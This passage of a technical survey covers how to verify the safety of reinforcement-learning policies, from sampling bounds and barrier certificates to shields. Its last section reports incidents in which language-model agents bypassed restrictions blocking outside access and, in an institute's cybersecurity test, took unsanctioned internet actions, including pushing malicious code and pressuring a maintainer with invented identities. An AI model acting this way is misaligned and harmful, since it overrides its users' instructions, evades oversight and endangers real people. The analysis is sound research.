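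The actual risk rose far less. Limits computed from 1,000 test runs of each adjusted policy stayed at about 2.5% over the same range. Most of that limit probably reflects the small number of tests, since even 1,000 runs without a failure would give a limit of 1.6% at the confidence level used for the base policy. With Projected PPO, the test-based limit was still about 2.5% at $\alpha=100$, and runs were 14% shorter than the base policy's. A policy trained without regard for the hazard was even faster at $\alpha=100$, but its average path went through the hazard.

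The formula is so pessimistic because it allows every action on a violating trajectory to become $\alpha$ times as likely at once. But the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely. An engineer who can safely run the new policy 1,000 times will usually get a more useful limit from those runs, so SPoRt is mainly useful when even the first run needs a guarantee.

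### CountingProVe

Sampling can also estimate the violation rate, the share of inputs on which a policy breaks a rule about one decision. CountingProVe is the randomised method that Marzari and colleagues propose for networks on which exact counting takes too long. To obtain a lower limit on the rate, it works as follows:

1. Try to count the violating inputs in the box exactly, but stop after a fraction of a second.
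2. If the count didn't finish, draw a sample of violating inputs and cut the box at their median along one dimension, so that each part holds about half of them.
3. Keep one part, chosen by a fair coin flip, and discard the other. Return to step 1 with the smaller box.
4. When an exact count succeeds after $s$ cuts, multiply the number of violating inputs by $2^s$ to make up for the discarded parts. Then multiply by $2^{-\beta}$, a small safety margin.
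5. Repeat the whole procedure $t$ times, keep the smallest estimate, and divide it by the number of inputs in the original box.

The proof relies on the coin flips, which give each violating input a one-half chance of surviving each cut, wherever the cuts fall. A violating input therefore survives all $s$ cuts with probability $2^{-s}$, so multiplying the count of survivors by $2^s$ gives the true number of violating inputs on average. The safety margin then scales that average by $2^{-\beta}$.

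Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds $c$ times its average with probability at most $1/c$. With $c=2^{\beta}$, a single estimate is too high with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. The smallest of $t$ independent estimates is too high only if all of them are, so it is a correct lower limit with probability at least

$$1-2^{-\beta t}.$$

Marzari and colleagues use $\beta=0.02$ and $t=350$. The safety margin lowers each estimate by only 1.4%, but a single repetition is guaranteed only a 1.4% chance of giving a correct limit. After 350 repetitions, the chance of error is at most $2^{-7}$, or 0.8%, so the confidence is above 99%. The limit remains valid even if badly placed cuts make it too low to be useful.

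To get an upper limit, the method counts the safe inputs in the same way and subtracts their share from 100%. Marzari and colleagues claim 99% confidence for the resulting interval. But each end can be wrong with a probability of 0.8%, so the proof guarantees only 98.4% for both together. Using 400 repetitions instead of 350 would fix this.

| Network | Inputs | Exact rate | Interval | Time in minutes |
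|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1 | 2 | 20.78% | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 |
| Random 2 | 2 | 55.22% | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 |
| Random 3 | 2 | 68.05% | 66.21% to 69.1% | 45 |
| Random 4 | 5 | unknown | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 |
| Random 5 | 5 | unknown | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 |
| Random 6 | 5 | unknown | 91.73% to 96.23% | 121 |
| Random 7 | 10 | unknown | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | unknown | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 |
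| ACAS Xu 2.3 | 5 | unknown | 1.23% to 4.21% | 241 |
| ACAS Xu 2.4 | 5 | unknown | 0.74% to 3.43% | 243 |
| ACAS Xu 2.5 | 5 | unknown | 1.67% to 4.10% | 240 |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | unknown | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 |

The intervals are between 2.4 and 4.8 percentage points wide, and they contain the true rate in all three cases where the exact counter finished.

The method is partly meant to help designers choose the safest of several networks, but the intervals here are too wide for that. All five ACAS Xu intervals contain the range from 2.35% to 3.43%, so designers can't use them to tell which network is safest.

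Plain sampling would have given similar intervals in far less time. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the error of a share estimated from $N$ independent samples:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\ \le\ 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

About 11,800 uniformly drawn inputs are enough to estimate the violation rate with an interval 3 percentage points wide at 99% confidence, whatever the size of the network. A computer can evaluate a small network on that many inputs in well under a second. CountingProVe may have an advantage when violations are too rare for sampling to find, because it counts every input in its final box. But it also uses samples to place its cuts, and the published table contains no case where violations are that rare.

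Later methods combine sampling with maps of the violating region. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues reports that, on the VCAS task, ε-ProVe covered 90.5% of the region in 0.65 seconds and RF-ProVe in 0.3 seconds, about 20 and 40 times as fast as PREMAP. In exchange, their maps had errors of 0.02% and 0.06%. On the task of joining an aircraft formation, RF-ProVe covered 90% in 66 seconds, more than PREMAP covered in ten times as long.

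### Sampled ranges inside a verifier

A verifier that computes ranges layer by layer tends to overestimate them. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) give the example of a small network whose output lies between −33 and 18.89, while simple range calculations give −56 to 32. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the input box and records the lowest and highest value at each unit, then uses these narrower ranges to draw the straight lines that bound each ReLU unit.

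Wilks's theory of tolerance limits gives the number of samples this takes, and for one end of a range the formula is the same as the zero-failure bound. After 2,995 samples, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of inputs would give a value below the lowest one recorded. The guarantee is weaker for a whole network, because 128 units have 256 such ends, and if 0.1% of inputs can fall beyond each, up to about a quarter of all inputs could fall beyond at least one. Wilks's result also doesn't limit how far beyond the range a value can be. Marzari and colleagues add bounds on the size of these errors from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample.

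Marzari and colleagues report that on image classifiers PT-LiRPA certified, with at least 99% confidence, input changes up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as two earlier probabilistic methods did, and up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods did. These are the best cases, and they acknowledge that the worst-case methods give a stronger guarantee. PT-LiRPA also gave answers for some competition problems on which leading exact tools reached no conclusion. According to the survey, it is ready for use on reinforcement learning policies, but only for rules about single decisions.

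The network built from the 3SAT formula outputs the forbidden value of 2 only at ten corners of the input box. Random inputs come close to the corners but practically never hit them, so the sampled ranges are slightly too narrow. Without correction, these ranges give an upper limit on the output just below 2, and the verifier reports that the network is safe, even though it is unsafe at those ten corners.

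### Sampling the memory of a recurrent policy

A recurrent policy can respond to the same observation with different actions, depending on its hidden state. It could arrive in front of a wall in different hidden states, and a tester may want to know how many of these would make it drive forward. Drawing hidden states at random gives a misleading answer, because most of the possible states never occur in a real run.

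*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents a method called RNN-ProVe. During training, it records which hidden states occur in which situations, and it trains a classifier to recognise them. For a given situation, it then draws random hidden states, keeps those the classifier accepts, and measures how often the policy chooses a forbidden action.

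The error margin is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that measurement, and the sampling error of the violation rate. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the last two. If the measured error rate is 1% and the other two terms are 2 percentage points each, a 5-point margin at 99.9% confidence takes about 10,400 samples to check the classifier and another 10,400 to check the policy.

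In the experiments, agents had to cross grids with obstacles. The table compares the results from one million random hidden states, at 99% confidence, with those of an exact method that used the same classifier.

| Grid | Without the classifier | RNN-ProVe | Exact method | Time: RNN-ProVe / exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.0 points | 1.43% | 0.03 s / 216 s |
| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 points | 13.01% | 0.02 s / 1,051 s |
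| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 points | none within 45 minutes | 0.02 s / timeout |

On the smallest grid, most of the apparent violations came from hidden states that don't occur. The two methods agreed closely where both finished, but they share a classifier, so their agreement tests only the sampling. A separate check on the 4 × 4 grid, using the true set of hidden states, gave 1.44%, so the classifier worked well there.

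Marzari and Marchesini also tested pairs of agents that had to push a box together, with the rule that both must push once they are in front of it. The method examines each agent separately and reports the worse result. The violation rates were 1.18% and 1.73%, with margins of 1.76 and 2.12 points. Both results are compatible with no violations, as is the result for the largest grid.

More samples would reduce only part of the margin, because on the 16 × 16 grid most of it comes from the classifier's error rate of 1.64%. The true margin may also be larger than stated, because the proof adds this error rate without adjusting for how few states the classifier accepted. It accepted only about 13% of the hidden states drawn on that grid. If it misjudged 1.64% of all the states drawn, as many as 13% of those it accepted could be wrong, and the violation rate among them could be off by more than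 the stated 2.61 points.

Rare violations are also a problem, as Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a violation rate to within 0.01 percentage points at 99% confidence takes about 265 million samples. If none of the samples contains a violation, the zero-failure bound needs only about 46,000 to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below 0.01%. The number of samples grows with $1/p$ for the zero-failure bound, where $p$ is the rate to be ruled out, and with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for Hoeffding's inequality, where $\varepsilon$ is the margin of error.

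The result is also a share of hidden states, each counted equally however often it occurs. Like the violation rate for ordinary policies, it isn't the probability of failure in use. The classifier learns from training runs, so it may be inaccurate on hidden states that arise only after deployment.

### Adversaries and changed environments

The main objection to statistical certificates is that they don't cover an adversary, who wouldn't choose the robot's starting position at random. If one position in a million leads to a crash, a random test will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The grid agents that collided only when researchers started them near their known weak spots were vulnerable in this way. Testing against a simulated attacker helps, but the certificate then covers only that attacker.

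Changes in the environment are a similar problem, which the theorem behind SPoRt partly addresses. If no transition becomes more than 1% more likely, the limit on the violation probability grows by a factor of at most $1.01^{100}\approx 2.7$ over 100 steps, or about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. If something happens that was impossible during testing, such as a new type of forklift crossing the robot's path, no such factor exists and the old runs give no guarantee.

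Defenders of statistical tests can reply that worst-case proofs also depend on a model of the environment. The pendulum proof by Akintunde and colleagues covers a piecewise-linear approximation, and their VerticalCAS proof covers a pilot with three possible accelerations. According to the survey by Marzari and colleagues, most verification methods assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while real systems face disturbances, model errors and changing conditions. A test on the real robot includes its friction and sensor noise, even if nobody knows how to describe them.

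This reply is strong only if the tests are run on the robot itself. At ten minutes per run, 2,995 runs take three weeks nonstop, and 3 million take 57 years. Certificates for very rare failures therefore almost always come from a simulator, which is also a model. A proof then has an advantage because it can cover every friction value in a range, while a sampling test requires a probability distribution over those values.

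The reply also doesn't apply to proofs about single decisions. These proofs need no model of the environment, so they hold against an attacker and in a new building. But they don't establish that following the rule at every step prevents a crash.

The survey argues that testing alone can't rule out failures in rare conditions, which is true for any finite number of runs. It also concedes that worst-case methods either miss rare events over long horizons or greatly overestimate them. For a warehouse robot whose surroundings change little, a limit of one crash in 1,000 runs, measured on the robot itself, may be more useful than a proof about an idealised floor. If someone stands to gain from making the robot crash, the average over random situations is the wrong measure, however many runs the tester does.

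## Constructed certificates: invariants, barrier functions and shields

Unrolling the closed loop takes another copy of the policy for every step, and a sampling test always leaves some risk of a violation. Induction can avoid both problems because, with the right set of states, checking a single step is enough to prove that a policy stays safe forever.

### Induction and the braking robot

Let $F$ be one step of the closed loop, and suppose that a set of states $C$ meets three conditions:

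1. Every starting state is in $C$.
2. $C$ contains no unsafe state.
3. If $s$ is in $C$, so is $F(s)$.

If a set $C$ contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and every step from a state in $C$ ends in $C$, then the system never reaches an unsafe state, however many steps it takes. Such a set is called an *inductive invariant*, and none of these conditions depends on the horizon $k$.

For the robot that drives straight at a wall, a state consists of the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$. Full braking lowers the speed by $a$ metres per second every second, so the robot's safety margin is its distance minus its stopping distance:

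$$h(d,v)=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Let $C$ contain the states in which $h$ is at least zero. If the robot brakes fully for $\tau$ seconds, its speed falls to $v-a\tau$ and its distance to $d-v\tau+a\tau^2/2$. The new margin is

$$d-v\tau+\frac{a\tau^2}{2}-\frac{(v-a\tau)^2}{2a}=d-\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

which is the same as before. (If the robot stops partway through the step, the calculation applies up to that moment.)

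Now suppose that the policy brakes fully unless its chosen action would keep the robot in $C$. Every step from $C$ then ends in $C$, because full braking preserves the margin and any other action the policy takes keeps it at zero or above. Inside $C$, the distance is never negative, and the robot can touch the wall only at zero speed. So a robot that starts in $C$ never crashes.

With $a=2$, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 1 metre to stop. If it makes ten decisions per second and is 1.3 metres from the wall, it can coast for one step to 1.1 metres. It then has to brake, because another step of coasting would take it to 0.9 metres, where its margin is −0.1. Only a robot that reacts continuously can wait until it is exactly 1 metre away. The policy that waits for the half-metre line has a margin of −0.5 when it gets there.

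The proof reduces the trajectory property to a rule about single decisions, which is that the policy must not choose an action that leaves $C$ from any state in $C$. Checking this rule takes one copy of the network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) also combines an invariant with a neural network verifier to prove safety over an infinite horizon. It restricts the inputs to physically possible values, such as the relative speeds a car can reach, because a network trained only on that range may behave badly outside it.

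### Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and k-induction

The margin $h$ is an example of a *barrier certificate*. In the version for discrete steps that Luo and Ma use, $h$ has to satisfy

$$h(s_0)\ge 0,\qquad h(s)<0 \text{ for unsafe } s,\qquad h(s)\ge 0\ \Rightarrow\ h(F(s))\ge 0,$$

where $s_0$ is any starting state. A stricter version replaces the last condition with $h(F(s))\ge\alpha\,h(s)$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.9$, for example, the robot can use up at most 10% of its margin per step.

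A parked robot also has a barrier certificate, so proving that a policy does its job takes something more. A *Lyapunov function* is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two ideas in a function $V$ with constants $\beta<\alpha$ and $\varepsilon>0$ (here $\alpha$ is a threshold on $V$):

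- $V(s)\le\beta$ for every starting state,
- $V(s)\ge\alpha$ for every unsafe state,
- $V(s)-V(F(s))\ge\varepsilon$ for every state with $V(s)\le\beta$ that isn't a goal state.

Low values of $V$ are good, unlike with $h$. Since $V$ falls at every step, it can't climb from $\beta$ to $\alpha$, so the system never becomes unsafe before it reaches the goal. If $V$ has a minimum $V_{\min}$, it also can't fall forever, so the system must reach the goal within about $(\beta-V_{\min})/\varepsilon$ steps.

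When nobody knows a suitable function, *k-induction* can sometimes prove the safety rule directly. "The robot hasn't hit the wall" isn't inductive, because a robot half a metre from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second satisfies the rule but is about to crash. With k-induction, the engineer assumes $k$ safe states in a row, proves that the next state is also safe, and checks the first $k$ states of every run separately.

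Suppose the braking robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second and slows by 0.2 metres per second with each step of braking. If it is ever outside $C$, it brakes fully and stops within ten steps. Its margin is still negative then, so it must have hit the wall. Eleven crash-free states in a row therefore prove that the robot was inside $C$ at the first of them, and it will stay inside $C$. A solver can establish this without the formula $v^2/(2a)$, but it needs 11 copies of the policy, which reintroduces some of the computation of unrolling.

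### Training a certificate for a spacecraft

School physics supplies the margin for the braking robot. For more complicated systems, Mandal and colleagues train a neural network to serve as $V$:

1. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Train the policy and the certificate together on sampled states until they satisfy the inequalities at every sample.
3. Have a sound and complete verifier search the whole region for a state that breaks an inequality.
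4. If there is one, add points near it to the training data and return to step 2. If there is none, the certificate is valid.

The test case is a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft that must dock with another. Its state has two position variables and two velocity variables. The craft must reach a square 0.7 metres wide around its target while keeping to a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second plus a small allowance that grows with distance. The policy network has two hidden layers of 20 units each, and the certificate network has two of 30.

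Ordinary training did not reliably produce safe policies. Mandal and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes and simulated 4,000 runs of each. Six of the seven docked in at least 99% of runs, but the share of safe runs ranged from 5% to 100%, with no clear relation to policy size. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, so unrolling would have meant verifying 50 or more copies of the policy at once.

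The basic certificate method succeeded in only 1 of 25 trials, each limited to 12 hours. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the value of $V$ by hand at goal states and unsafe states, which left the network less to learn. This worked for small starting regions, but not when the region extended up to 4 metres from the target in each direction.

To go further, they trained a chain of policies, each with its own certificate. The first policy docks from nearby. Each later policy only has to bring the craft into the region that the previous policy's certificate covers.

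| Starting positions, each direction | Policies in the chain | Successful trials | Time for successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 m | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.2 to 2.3 hours |
| up to 3 m | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 to 2.7 hours |
| up to 4 m | 1 | 0 of 5 | over 12 hours |
| up to 4 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.6 to 1.9 hours |
| up to 7 m | 3 | 5 of 5 | 2.5 to 3.0 hours |
| up to 11 m | 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.7 to 9.1 hours |

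The times for chains apparently include the fastest run of each earlier stage but not the failed runs. All the chains in the table start from the 3-metre stage, which failed in three of its five trials. Adding stages doesn't always reduce the time. For a 6-metre region, a chain of four policies took 3.9 hours on average and a chain of five took 6.0.

Mandal and colleagues also changed the task to make verification easier. They reduced the hidden layers of the original benchmark policy from 256 units to 20, removed two inputs and rewrote part of the reward to discourage spiral paths. The benchmark started the craft 150 metres away, far outside the largest certified region. The docking guarantee is also weak in one respect, because $\varepsilon$ is only $10^{-7}$. The certificate therefore allows up to 110 million steps for $V$ to fall from its starting limit of 1 to −10, the value they assigned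 to the goal.

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) studied the same docking problem. It used k-induction to prove that the craft eventually docks, again with a policy trained to be easy to verify. Reachability analysis, which computes the states the craft can reach, produced no formal guarantee.

### Shields

A *shield* replaces a policy's action when that action could lead to a violation. The engineer doesn't have to verify the network, so its size doesn't matter, but the shield does need a model of the environment.

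For a finite table of states, let $m_t(s)$ be the lowest probability of a violation within $t$ steps that any policy can achieve from state $s$. A program computes it step by step, as in the calculation for Markov chains, but picks the safest action in each state. The risk of action $a$ over a horizon of $H$ steps is then

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,m_{H-1}(s').$$

Suppose that driving forward hits the wall with probability 0.2 and otherwise leads to a state with a minimum risk of 0.01. The risk of driving forward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208. If turning always leads to a state with a minimum risk of 0.01, then a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows turning and blocks driving forward.

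*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a moving robot at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. If the robot keeps its speed, it reaches position 5, from which even braking ends in a collision within two steps. The shield therefore allows only braking. Shields are usually large tables that don't show the reasons for a decision, so Rieder and colleagues also generate small decision trees that explain why the shield blocks an action.

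At run time, a *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a *post-shield* lets the policy choose and replaces the action if its risk exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that provides both. If every action exceeds the threshold, the pre-shield allows only the least risky ones. For a post-shield, the user chooses the replacement action, such as braking. The library computes the risks once, before training starts.

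The user still has to write the model in a specialised language, along with a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that this can take considerable effort. They generate the models automatically for a set of small grid worlds, but a warehouse has no such generator.

**Thresholds above zero.** A classical shield permits an action only if it carries no risk over an unlimited horizon. The states from which this is possible form an invariant set, so the guarantee lasts forever. A shield with a positive threshold gives a much weaker guarantee, because its risk calculation assumes that the robot behaves as safely as possible after the current action, but the policy may take another risk at the next step. If the policy takes 50 separate risks of 5%, each permitted by the shield, its chance of a violation is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%.

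*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) identifies this flaw in a common type of shield and proves that no shield can fully repair it. The counterexample can be pictured as a robot that enters a left or right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor contains a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the specification permits a crash probability of at most 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one corridor meets the specification, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. A shield that permits both shortcuts is therefore unsafe, while a shield that blocks either one interferes with an acceptable policy. The shield has information only about the corridor the robot has entered, so it can't take into account what the policy would have done in the other.

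Heck and colleagues drop the requirement that a shield never interfere with an acceptable policy. Their shields track the history and gradually permit more behaviour while keeping the total risk below the limit. In their experiments, these shields permitted significantly more behaviour than other safe shields, but building them can require many recorded histories.

Some shields simulate only a few steps ahead. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) points out that such a shield can let an agent enter a state from which a violation is unavoidable but still beyond the horizon. A braking robot 0.9 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second hits it after about 0.7 seconds. At ten decisions per second, a shield that looks five steps ahead covers only 0.5 seconds, so it wouldn't detect the crash.

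He et al. replace the handwritten model with one that the agent learns from experience and uses to simulate possible futures. This reduces unsafe behaviour in training but loses the formal guarantee, because the learned model may be wrong.

Luo and Ma also learn the model, together with a barrier certificate. The agent tries a new action only if every next state possible under the model stays inside the certified region, and otherwise uses a certified policy. Their method had no safety violations during training on tasks with two to four state variables, where earlier methods often had hundreds. But the certificate relies on a learned model and an inexact search for counterexamples, and they don't claim an end-to-end formal guarantee.

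Testing a proposed safe region on separate data can give a statistical guarantee. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one batch of data to enlarge the region and another to certify it, and updates the shield to use the new region only if it passes. This avoids testing the region on the same data used to choose it.

### Keeping a certificate while the policy changes

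Retraining a certified policy for a new task normally invalidates its certificate. A shield would still block unsafe actions, but the policy might no longer be safe on its own. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead limits how far the policy's weights can move during retraining.

SafeAdapt starts with a list of every state in which some action could lead directly to an unsafe state. It then computes a range for each weight such that every combination of weights within these ranges chooses a safe action in every listed state. After each training update, it moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest end. SafeAdapt's guarantee doesn't depend on the length of a run, whereas the guarantee of SPoRt, a method by Cloete and colleagues that limits changes in action probabilities, weakens as runs get longer.

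The certificate checks whether the combined probability of a state's $m$ safe actions is above $m/(m+1)$. If it is, at least one safe action has a probability above $1/(m+1)$. All the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most likely action must be safe. With three safe actions out of four, the threshold is 75%. The test can reject a safe policy, but it never passes an unsafe one.

Anisimov and colleagues tried this on Frozen Lake, a grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They trained policies on one 4 × 4 map, then retrained them on another, with ten random seeds. One baseline, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), penalises but does not forbid changes to weights that were important for the first map.

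| Retraining method | First map: dangerous states with a safe choice | First map: safe runs | Second map: runs that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a second grid world, where the agent has to avoid poisoned apples, all three methods produced only safe runs on the first task. The two baselines still chose an unsafe action in about 7% of the dangerous states, but this did not show up in their runs. On an 8 × 8 version of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the first map but did slightly worse on the second.

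The guarantee covers only the first task, so an agent could still fall into a new hole on the second map. It also requires a finite list of states and looks only one step ahead. For the braking robot, labelling an action as unsafe only if it causes an immediate crash would miss the states in which a crash is already unavoidable. The engineer would have to label as unsafe every action that takes the robot out of $C$, which requires knowing the invariant set first.

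### What a certificate costs to find and check

Induction removes the horizon from the exponent of the worst-case verification time, but the network size and the state dimension remain in it. A verifier still has to check that no state in $C$ leads out of $C$, which in the worst case is as hard as any other question about a single decision.

Finding $C$ can take even more computation. One standard approach divides the range of each state variable into cells and marks every cell that contains an unsafe state. It then marks every cell where all available actions might lead to a marked cell, and repeats this step until it marks no new cells. The unmarked cells form an invariant set for a policy that always picks an action leading only to unmarked cells. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* solves a continuous version of this problem, usually by storing a safety margin at each point of a grid.

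With 100 cells per variable, a grid needs 10,000 cells for the braking robot, 100 million for the spacecraft, and $10^{24}$ for a system with 12 state variables. Training a certificate network avoids the grid, but either a verifier has to check the network or the engineer has to accept an inexact search like that of Luo and Ma.

The result may also be too cautious to be useful. If an engineer adds a metre to the braking robot's stopping distance, the new set is still invariant and the proof still works, but the robot can never reach a shelf half a metre from the wall. In the extreme case, $C$ contains only states in which the robot is parked. Luo and Ma therefore reward larger certified regions in training. SafeAdapt has a similar limitation, since the permitted range of weights may not contain a policy that can do the new task.

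### Abstraction and splitting

*Abstraction* reduces the number of states by grouping similar ones. The office robot has 400 states, but a rule that concerns only its location needs just five, provided the robot's movements don't depend on the other features. Pranger and Könighofer recommend this kind of simplification before computing a shield.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) applies abstraction to continuous states and stochastic policies. For each group of states, a solver finds the lowest and highest probability of the policy taking each action. Assuming the worst probabilities within these ranges at every step gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within $k$ steps. Paths that reach the same group can share the rest of the calculation, like paths that reach the same state in a tabular model.

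Groups that are too large make the bound useless. Suppose the probability that a policy takes a fatal action is between 1% and 4% at each step, depending on where in the group the robot is. Over ten steps, the abstraction gives an upper bound of 34% on the probability of a fatal action, even if the robot always stays where the probability per step is 1% and the true total is 10%. Bacci and Parker split such groups until the bounds are tight enough, which increases the number of groups again.

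Bak and Tran used another form of abstraction for ACAS Xu. They rounded aircraft states to a grid, which usually let them find a collision in less than a minute. Bacci and Parker's bound also holds for the original policy in their model, while Bak and Tran's safety proof holds only for the rounded system.

Splitting the proof into parts can help more when the network is large. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) reports that leading tools can't in practice check the third condition of induction for the network and environment together. Its compositional method took seconds for networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. For the braking robot, a natural split would be to prove that the network brakes wherever it has to, without analyzing the motion, and to prove separately that braking preserves the margin, without analyzing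 the network.

However, the user has to supply a candidate invariant, and the method only checks whether it works. The chain of spacecraft policies splits the problem by region instead. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) covers certificates for systems made of connected parts.

### Whether certificates refute the exponential barrier

These demonstrations are consistent with the complexity proofs, which concern the worst case and allow any number of easy cases. The engineers here created easy cases by choosing small networks, changing rewards and inputs, and retraining policies until a proof succeeded. A verifier that receives a finished policy from someone else can't make these changes.

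Every safe closed loop has an invariant set, the set of all states it ever reaches, but this set may have no simple description. Some safe loops built from piecewise-linear parts have no invariant that a finite combination of linear inequalities can describe. This follows from a proof by Akintunde and colleagues that no algorithm can decide whether any given loop of this kind is safe. If every safe loop had such an invariant, one program could look for it by checking every combination in turn, while a second program searched for violations at longer and longer horizons. One of the two would always succeed, and together they would be an algorithm for deciding safety.

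Certificates can therefore avoid exponential growth with the horizon when someone knows the system's dynamics and can find a simple invariant. A shield can also avoid growth with the size of the network. Systems with many state variables generally remain difficult for both methods, and most measured results come from systems with few variables or small grids.

The proofs also depend on assumptions about motion. If a wet floor reduces the braking robot's deceleration from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, a robot that starts braking 1 metre from the wall at 2 metres per second hits it at 1 metre per second. An engineer can allow for this by using the lowest plausible value of $a$, which makes $C$ smaller. For a robot among people, the engineer would also need limits on how people might move, and limits loose enough to hold in practice may leave the robot almost nowhere to go.

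## Reports on language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of one. It becomes an agent when software lets it act through *tool calls*, such as running a program, opening a web page or sending a message. The software carries out each call and adds the result to the text. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks. The network is the policy, and its environment is the computers and people it can reach.

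### A state made of text

The policy's input is the text so far, which consists of its instructions, its own notes and the results of its tool calls. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{1000}=10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens (about two pages), compared with about $10^{26}$ possible inputs for the wheeled robot. The state of the closed loop also includes the contents of every machine the agent can change.

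The text grows with every step, so the state dimension grows with the horizon. Paths can't merge as they do in a table of states, because two histories that differ by one token stay different for the rest of the run unless the software shortens or summarises them.

The undecidability proofs relied on contrived policies or environments that imitate a computer. An agent that can write and run programs already has a general-purpose computer in its environment, but the theorem still doesn't strictly apply because that computer's memory is finite.

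OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes agents that work on their own for hours, days or even weeks. The exact tools described earlier work over a few steps on networks with tens to thousands of units, while a large language model has billions of weights.

### "Stay within the authorised scope"

Above all, developers want these agents to do only what the user has authorised, but this rule has no agreed formal definition. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user told an agent to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark it was working on included instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. The agent followed the benchmark's instructions and bypassed restrictions meant to block outside access.

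Most people would say that the user's instruction should have taken priority. To turn that judgement into a formula, someone would have to define which pieces of text count as instructions, who has the authority to give them, and what each one permits in cases it doesn't mention.

A rule about single actions isn't enough either. OpenAI found that each step of a run can look acceptable while the sequence produces an outcome nobody would have approved. The braking robot has the same problem, but for an agent's run no formula like $v^2/(2a)$ gives the point at which a series of harmless-looking steps becomes a violation.

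People also disagree about whether a failed attempt is a violation. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, argues that an incident should count as a violation once there is intent or an attempt, even if a safeguard stops the agent or it gives up for strategic reasons. That standard seems right for predicting what an agent will do when a safeguard fails. But it requires a tester to infer intent from text, which isn't necessary when checking for a collision.

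### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models as agents in 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

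The 19 actions clustered into a few connected lines of activity, so the better unit for statistics is the run. The overall rate is 10 in 122, or 8.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. AISI attributes 17 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
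|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The figure of 8.2% therefore depends heavily on how often AISI ran each model. The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and other material it had left behind. The 122 runs therefore contain less information than 122 independent runs would. Intervals that accounted for this would be wider, but the published counts aren't enough to calculate by how much.

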